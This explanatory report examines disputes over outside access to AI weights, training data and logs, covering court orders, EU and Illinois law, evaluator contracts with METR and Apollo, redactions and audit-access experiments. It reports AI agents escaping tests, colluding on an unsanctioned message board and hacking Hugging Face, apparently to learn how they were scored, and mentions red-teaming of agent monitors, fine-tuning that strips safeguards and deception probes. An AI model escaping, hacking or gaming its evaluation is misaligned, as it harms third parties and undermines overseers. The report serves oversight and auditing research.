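# Settling disputes over access to AI models, training data and logs

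## What is requested, why it is refused and who can decide

People outside the companies that develop AI models often want to examine material that only those companies hold. A newspaper suing over copyright wants to know whether a chatbot repeated its articles. A regulator investigating an accident wants to test the model involved, and an auditor or an academic may want to check a company's claims about its model's safety. They mostly ask for the model's weights, its training data or the logs of its use. Developers often refuse, or offer less than the requester wanted, saying that disclosure would give away trade secrets, endanger security or expose users' private conversations.

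Both sides have a point, as strong advocates of access concede. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular outside audits of the leading developers because outsiders cannot judge a company's safety claims from public information alone. They also accept that many of the relevant details are "legitimately confidential". This leaves open who decides when a requester and a developer disagree about a particular item. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the contest between auditors and companies as an unresolved tug-of-war.

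### Weights, training data and logs

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model without further help from the developer.

An evaluator with access to a model's weights can run tests that are not possible by questioning the model alone. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user. By asking questions, an evaluator can collect cases in which the model treated conservatives and liberals alike, but the next answer might differ. With the weights, the evaluator can check whether the values the model computes internally reflect the user's politics. If they don't, that is much stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find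 out whether it still has a dangerous ability despite its safety training.

Fine-tuning also makes a leak dangerous. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo the safety measures built into a large language model. Someone who stole the weights could therefore remove the model's safeguards, and nobody could get the copy back.

Training data is the text, images and other material a model learned from. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. A copyright holder may need the data to find out whether a developer used a particular work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safety evaluators can use it to infer what dangerous capabilities a model may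 have picked up. A leaked dataset could show competitors how the developer selects and filters its data, and show attackers how it trains for safety, though it would not give anyone a working model.

Logs are records of what users or agents sent to a model and what it did in reply. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, often with little supervision. Logs show what a model did, such as whether a chatbot gave readers whole news articles or which systems an agent entered, whereas weights and training data reveal what it might do. A leak of logs would harm users most, because they may have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Records of a developer's own safety tests pose a different risk because they can contain details about pathogens or weak points in the model's safeguards.

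### Levels of access

Evaluators describe their access in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, a requester sends inputs to the model and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, and allows fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues added the term outside-the-box access for access to material around the model, such as training data, source code, documents, logs and the results of internal tests. A requester can have extensive outside-the-box access without any access to the model itself, or the reverse.

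An evaluator can do white-box testing without having a copy of the model. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator run any test on the model's internals through an interface, an arrangement that Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access.

Definitions of "white-box access" vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* excludes source code, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes it but usually leaves out the training data. A contract that promises "white-box access" without listing the items can therefore lead to a dispute over what must be provided.

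Most outside evaluators have had little access. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers often restricted them to black-box access and gave them days rather than weeks to work. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees.

### Three objections that need different answers

A trade secret must meet a legal definition, so not everything a company would prefer to keep quiet qualifies. In US federal law, the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information has independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) requires that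 people in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer's unpublished weights and its methods for filtering data easily fit both definitions.

Both definitions depend on the holder's own precautions, so a developer that hands material to strangers without conditions risks losing the protection. This gives even a cooperative company a legal reason to insist on terms. But a secret stays secret when the person who learns it has a duty to keep it, and under the US statute disclosure in breach of such a duty counts as misappropriation. Confidentiality is therefore the natural answer to this objection. However, the statute treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret, so a developer worried that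 an evaluator will work out a model's design from its outputs has good reason to forbid that by contract.

Confidentiality does much less for security. A company can sue someone who leaks its weights and may recover money, but that doesn't undo the leak, and much of the harm may fall on people outside the agreement. It is better to prevent copying. Casper and colleagues argue that remote interfaces, supervised rooms on the developer's premises and binding legal duties can together reduce the risk of a leak to roughly the level the company already accepts from its own staff. If they are right, security is mainly a reason to control how a requester gets access, and a weak reason to refuse it.

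Sharing a small subset of a model's weights would probably do no harm, but certain internal values that look innocuous may let a clever recipient reconstruct the weights. Whether a request mentions weights is therefore a poor guide to its danger, and somebody has to examine the item requested. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers need a process for raising grievances about particular requests and having someone adjudicate them.

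The people whose privacy is at risk are usually absent from the dispute. When a court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other publishers, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected on behalf of "millions of non-party ChatGPT users". The company wrote that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their copyrights. The magistrate judge thought the other logs could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she found that three safeguards sufficiently addressed the privacy concern: a sample of 20 million logs instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order, which limits what the recipients may do with the logs.

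OpenAI was defending its own interests as well as its users'. These aligned in that case, but a company may also cite privacy to withhold embarrassing logs, or give up users' data to end an expensive dispute. A confidentiality agreement between the requester and the developer does not resolve users' privacy concerns either, since they never agreed to it. Whoever decides has to consider users' interests separately from the company's, and ask whether fewer records, or records with names removed, would answer the requester's question.

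### Who rules on a refusal

What happens after a refusal depends almost entirely on who is asking.

| Requester | Source of any right to access | Who rules on a refusal | If the developer still refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigant | Court rules on discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial | The judge in the case | The other side can ask the judge for sanctions |
| Regulator (here the European Commission) | Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | The Commission itself, in a formal decision | A fine of up to 3% of yearly sales |
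| Contracted auditor | The contract; in Illinois, from 2028, also a statute | Nobody, unless the contract promised the item and the auditor sues, or names someone to decide | The auditor can withdraw or report the gap; in Illinois the Attorney General can seek a penalty |
| Independent researcher | None in general; EU law opens some data held by large online platforms | Nobody, outside that EU route | Nothing |

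Litigants can take access disputes to court, the most familiar forum. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a district judge upheld the order for the 20 million logs in January 2026. A court can decide on penalties separately. In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs but put off deciding whether to sanction the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

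The European Commission has broad formal powers to evaluate general-purpose models. *Article 92* allows it to do so to check compliance when the information it has already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate Union-wide risks. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation.

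The Commission both makes the request and is the first to judge it. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply to the Commission. These powers are new. After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations, the Commission sent both companies written questions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing their answers in early December. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers those incidents, since it exempts research.

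Auditors are in a weaker position. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant them non-public access through one-off private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual outside audits of large developers. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

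The access clause in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. The penalties section covers a developer that fails to have the required audit performed, but it does not mention one that hires an auditor and then withholds a document. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the document was not the audit the law required. The auditor cannot take that argument to court under the bill, which creates no private right to sue.

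Elsewhere, an auditor who is refused something the contract does not promise has no one to appeal to, and most independent researchers have no contract. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and that bodies to settle disputes are only beginning to form. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state designate independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems independently of their developers, but it does not require any developer to give them access.

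Official status does not always help either, since an order may go to a body that does not hold the data. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's Auditor General asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an algorithm the agency used. The agency depended on an outside software company for such requests and failed to supply complete, credible data in time, which hampered later audits.

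### Access, terms and publication

A requester may have to win separate arguments about getting access, the terms of that access, and disclosing what they find. All three issues arose when OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate one of the summer's incidents, in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved. The terms gave them six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

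Arguments about the terms of access can do as much damage as a refusal. In the copyright case, OpenAI offered to search the logs itself and hand over the conversations that involved the publishers' work. That would have given the publishers some evidence, but OpenAI would have selected it, and the court rejected the offer. Illinois will let developers forbid auditors from copying documents, restrict their note-taking and require them to read on the premises. These precautions are sensible for a file about security weaknesses but could make a large dataset very hard to analyse.

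A duty of confidentiality may prevent an auditor who sees everything from warning the public about it. Under the Illinois law, the developer publishes the audit report and chooses what to redact. It must describe and justify the redactions, but only as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted version, but according to DLA Piper (2026) no state body has an explicit right to see it.

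## Access by agreement, where the developer has the last word

An evaluator without a statute or court order sees only what the developer agrees to show. In 2026, the terms of enough private contracts became public to allow a comparison. Many involve METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though developers give it access and credit for running their models. METR says it has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Few outsiders have a stronger bargaining position, so its contracts are a good guide to the most an evaluator can get by agreement.

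### What a contract settles

A contract first sets which models and records the evaluator may see, for what purpose and for how long. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to assess a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. METR would decide what to look for and how, but only within that run.

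Even an agreement with a generous scope may leave the developer free to refuse particular items. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had that freedom when METR studied its research between August and October 2026, although METR still got more than it had expected. A developer can also decline a review altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. No British law required it to do so.

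The developer also chooses who gets access, which matters most for embedded evaluators. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that these evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having the company's employees watch them work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since the same few organisations evaluate competing companies. But a strict ban would shrink an already small pool of experts, and evaluators who know only one company can't compare it with others.

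In return for access, the evaluator promises to keep what it learns confidential. This protects the developer legally but doesn't prevent outsiders from stealing the information from the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used it to run up charges on publicly available models. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and put more money into security. Developers have good reason to ask how an evaluator will store confidential material, or to insist that it take none away.

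Before publication, the evaluator normally shows the developer a draft. A developer with a right of approval can block the report. A developer with only a right to redact can remove information but cannot change the conclusions. In May 2026 METR reported on the risk of AI agents deliberately doing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

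Redactions are sometimes minor. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what was missing from the public version of the report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

### The Hugging Face inquiry and the September promises

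At the end of July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published a post (listed in its *Updates*) on the questions that outside investigators of such incidents should answer and the access they might need. OpenAI then gave narrow access, limited to six days and seven agreed questions, with no use of the main model.

The three researchers still learned a lot. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Records were enough to establish this, but they are less useful for explaining it. METR thought the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored. With access to the model, the researchers could have recreated the situation, changed one detail and seen whether the agents still attacked. Agreeing the questions in advance also made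 it harder to follow up on unexpected findings.

In September both companies promised much more. On the 12th Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would also embed evaluators with employee-level access, and days later OpenAI said the evaluators should have "editorial independence". Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

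The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has set minimum conditions for their work, covering independence from the developer, adequate access and openness about methods. The Forum can't impose these conditions. They help its members refuse bad terms together, but a developer can still look for an evaluator who accepts less.

Even when an evaluator has editorial independence, a developer can leave its conclusions untouched but remove the evidence for them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in late September, Cotra (2026) argued that the AI field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. In a mature field, an auditor checks a company's claims by methods that others know and accept, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, an independent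 verdict without published evidence is worth less in AI than in accounting.

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in negotiations with them. One problem was that judging a model's risk can require information that a company considers crucial intellectual property. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

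Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work. That may prevent honest mistakes, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large. Reuters also saw a contract that, according to Stan, stated that laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, some developers have accepted terms more generous to evaluators than those Anthropic and OpenAI described.

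Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

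Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But unlike METR, bank examiners report to a regulator that can see everything and act on it, so it matters much less that the public can't read their files.

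### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its biggest test of these arrangements on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, it had studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Evaluators would call this extensive outside-the-box access.

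Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier pace. METR also thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase, about 80% by its subjective estimate, though Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the share.

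The published numbers leave open how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR's main analysis used an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing has changed, and 2.9 would mean that a year's progress at the earlier rate now takes about four months. METR judged that the true figure was probably near two, drawing on further evidence, some of which readers cannot see.

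METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more harmful, since other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

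Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster.

This is a better argument than a bare appeal to trade secrets. If AI is advancing dangerously fast, publishing methods that speed it up could harm everyone. But the argument also suits a company that was preparing to go public that month and had a strong commercial reason to keep rivals from catching up. An outsider can't tell which redactions prevented a dangerous leak and which protected a competitive advantage, and under the contract only Anthropic had to decide.

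The public still learned something through METR's access that it would not otherwise have known. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same report, in which, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

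In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had published unwelcome findings before. When it reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026), it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish this. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

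Anthropic seems to have kept its promise not to control METR's conclusions. The dispute is over the evidence, where the terms look inconsistent. The October announcement limited redactions to predefined categories, but METR wrote in November that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". The most likely explanation is that METR was working under two agreements. The assessment began two months before the announcement, and METR described the broad redaction right as part of that assessment. The access also differed. For the assessment, METR got records and interviews, and Anthropic could turn down requests, while the October terms let six people use internal tools.

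This is an inference from the dates and the terms, made without seeing the contracts. It does not show whether Anthropic chose to apply the narrower terms, which it had announced by the time METR published. The categories may be wide enough that the choice made no difference. Anthropic had named computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and a study of how fast a company improves its models is largely about those subjects. Since Anthropic also decides what belongs in a category, METR might have lost much the same evidence under the October terms.

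### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. OpenAI said it would give them access to "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needed. These could include saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

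METR had already done some testing of this kind. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results on its *Updates* page in October. The November plan includes another assessment of the monitors, as well as the assessment of the training run.

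Apollo published the most informative terms. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports, which will include the questions they could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. The word "request" leaves open what happens if Apollo disagrees.

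A stricter rule applies to anything Apollo learns by talking to staff. Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, since an employee may misremember or speak imprecisely. But an employee who knows about a problem that nobody wrote down can't get it into the report without the company's help. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which makes it harder for the company to quietly suppress a serious allegation.

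| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the developer could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, summer 2026 | Material at OpenAI's offices for six days, to answer seven agreed questions; no queries to the main model | Any non-public information |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to November | Scores, internal measurements and interviews; Anthropic could refuse requests | Any non-public information |
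| Anthropic's terms for six METR staff, from October | Internal tools, much as its own risk teams do | Information in predefined categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
| Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Confidential information, on request; statements by staff without attestation or independent proof |

Critics objected that OpenAI had promised more. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without being legally required to. But the agreements did not provide the employee-level access that Altman had pledged in September. When OpenAI announced them, it presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that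 others criticised the restrictions on access.

OpenAI calls this a first phase, and there is a case for starting with what each evaluation needs, since someone testing a monitor doesn't need to see everything. But OpenAI has to agree to what counts as needed. An evaluator looking for misbehaviour that the company has missed may not know in advance which records will show it and, unlike an employee, can't look through other records to find it.

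Goodfire's role differs because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. It may be valuable, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust OpenAI more. Payment also complicates Anthropic's programme. Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, whereas METR takes no fee.

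### A parliamentary committee asks for the rest

In Britain, a House of Commons committee tried to get material that METR could not publish. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. He asked for either the complete report on research acceleration by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction.

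On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to supply either the unredacted report or the omitted material. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". In the letter, White gave a general reason for the redactions but did not explain each one.

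Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that a parliamentary committee could still be shown it in confidence.

Byrne's argument is stronger than Anthropic's. Anthropic says it worries that other developers would learn from the redacted material, but they would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR in confidence. To refuse again, it would need to explain why sharing it with the committee is riskier than sharing it with METR.

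Anthropic might be able to justify refusing a parliamentary committee access that it gives METR. METR works under a contract that Anthropic can enforce, but nobody can sue members of Parliament for what they say in parliamentary proceedings. A committee's members and staff also have no particular experience of guarding AI secrets from spies. These are reasons to offer the committee a supervised reading room, or to let a technical adviser inspect the material on its behalf, before refusing access altogether.

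The committee has no one to rule on whether Anthropic's refusal is justified, so for now Anthropic decides that itself. Commons committees have a formal power to send for papers, but Parliament has no reliable way to punish a company that refuses.

### What METR gains by publishing its limits

METR responds to this by telling readers what it could not see or say. Under its agreement for the November assessment, it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and described the other important redactions where they occurred in the text.

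Disclosing redactions is much better than omitting evidence silently. A reader who knows that the evidence for a conclusion is missing can trust the conclusion less. Disclosure also has a downside for the developer, because the redactions themselves become news. Others can also learn from it what to ask for. The House of Commons committee could request the missing evidence three weeks later because METR had made clear that it existed.

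METR has sometimes gone further and judged whether redactions were justified, after Anthropic let it compare the public and private versions of the company's risk reports. METR (2025) found the redactions in the first report justified on balance. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed the redaction decisions against four criteria, including their scope. An evaluator who has read the redacted passages can give outsiders a useful second opinion on whether the redactions were needed.

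METR can give its opinion that a redaction is unjustified, but it cannot restore the redacted text. It is also poorly placed to judge redactions to its own work, because it is then a party to the dispute. In November it recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

The remedy also works badly for material that a developer leaves out from the start, so a company can avoid an argument about redactions by writing less. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions to comment on, yet relied substantially on non-public evidence. The review did not judge whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

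Some limits are hard to describe. METR wrote that it could not explain some of the November redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Its right to mention redactions at all comes from the contract. An evaluator with less standing may not obtain that right, or may hesitate to use it against a company whose goodwill it needs for the next assessment. Publishing the limits makes a developer's power visible and sometimes embarrassing, so it helps most when the developer cares about its reputation.

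### Researchers without a contract

Most academics, journalists and hobbyists who test AI models open an account and accept the same terms of use as any other customer, without negotiating. Those terms commonly forbid people to produce harmful material, reverse engineer the system or get around a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try to get around the safeguards to find out whether they work.

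*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies could suspend researchers' accounts, often with little explanation or chance of appeal, and that researchers also feared lawsuits. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it would produce recognisable film characters. Southen opened new accounts to continue, and the company banned those too. Even a newspaper with good lawyers can be accused of wrongdoing. In the copyright case over ChatGPT, OpenAI told the court in 2024 that the New York Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". The newspaper said it had only looked for copies of its own articles.

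Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting weaknesses. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who look for security flaws. The second was not to suspend accounts for such research. Because a company can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal by what they type, the group suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

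Developers have a legitimate concern that anyone they catch extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. Having an outside body vet researchers would address much of this concern. It would also take the decision about who counts as a genuine researcher away from the company under examination, which could otherwise use it to exclude critics.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the idea by proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that would protect the people who use them, and a central body to pass reports on, since a flaw in one company's model often turns up in others. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that developers can choose to adopt.

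A safe harbour would protect the access researchers already have. It would not give them weights, training data or logs, so it can't replace the contracts METR and Apollo have. But it would be a small concession for developers, since anyone with an account can already send the same questions to the model.

Supporters also sought some legal protection. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, grants exemptions for particular uses. One already covers research into security flaws, and researchers asked for another that would clearly cover studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

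In October 2024, the Copyright Office advised against exempting AI researchers from the law against breaking digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress followed the advice. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' difficulties came from AI companies' control of their own platforms, not from that law. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

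The Office was probably right on the narrow legal point. An exemption would have protected researchers from one kind of lawsuit, and fear of that lawsuit may have kept some people from doing useful work. But an exemption could not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of its terms. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027, and the Librarian will still have no power to make a developer restore a researcher's access.

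## How much access a question needs, and how to give it without a copy

When a developer offers an evaluator less access than it asked for, the two usually disagree about whether the rest is necessary. Anyone deciding between them has to judge proportionality, which means weighing the burden and risk of the access against its value for the question the evaluator wants to answer. That takes evidence about what each kind of access adds. Earlier studies had usually treated only one resource as scarce, whether access, data or computing power. In experiments published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues varied all three together to find out whether an auditor could make up for a lack of one with more of another.

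### Measuring what access is worth

In these experiments a probe, which is a small neural network, plays the part of the auditor. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a question about a model, such as whether its reply is a lie, and a score for how well the probe answers it.
2. They decide how much of the model's internals the probe can see, how many queries it gets and how large it can be.
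3. They train the probe on examples to which they know the answer, then score it on examples it has not seen.
4. They repeat this for every combination of access, data and probe size, and keep the best score they can get from each.
5. They draw curves through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map.

The lowest level of access is the model's answer alone. The next level adds the model's confidence in that answer. Further levels add its hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and answer, starting with the one nearest the answer. If a curve connects a point with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, an auditor can trade access for data, or data for access, without loss. If extra access never leads to a better curve, the auditor doesn't need it.

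| Question | Models examined | Data | Size of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

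The outputs were almost enough to measure fairness. The probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, since the difference is calculated from the outputs.

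A developer facing a discrimination audit could therefore reasonably refuse access to the internals if it allowed the auditor plenty of queries. The refusal is harder to defend when the auditor wants to rule out unequal treatment on inputs nobody has tried, as in the earlier sycophancy example.

Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In the second experiment, a dishonest developer took the auditor's query but returned the model's answer to a different, similar input. The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Given only the answers, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. On average, adding the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08, adding the hidden layer nearest the answer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the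 layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05, to roughly 0.69. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

Those figures apply to careful cheating, because the researchers picked false answers whose confidence resembled that of the true ones. When they instead used the closest input with the opposite answer, the model's confidence revealed the deception almost every time. A requester who fears carelessness or crude deception can therefore manage with less access than one who fears skilled deception.

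### Swapping internals for transcripts

The experiment on lies comes closest to a real audit, because it used large language models. A user asked each model whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a city", was true. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

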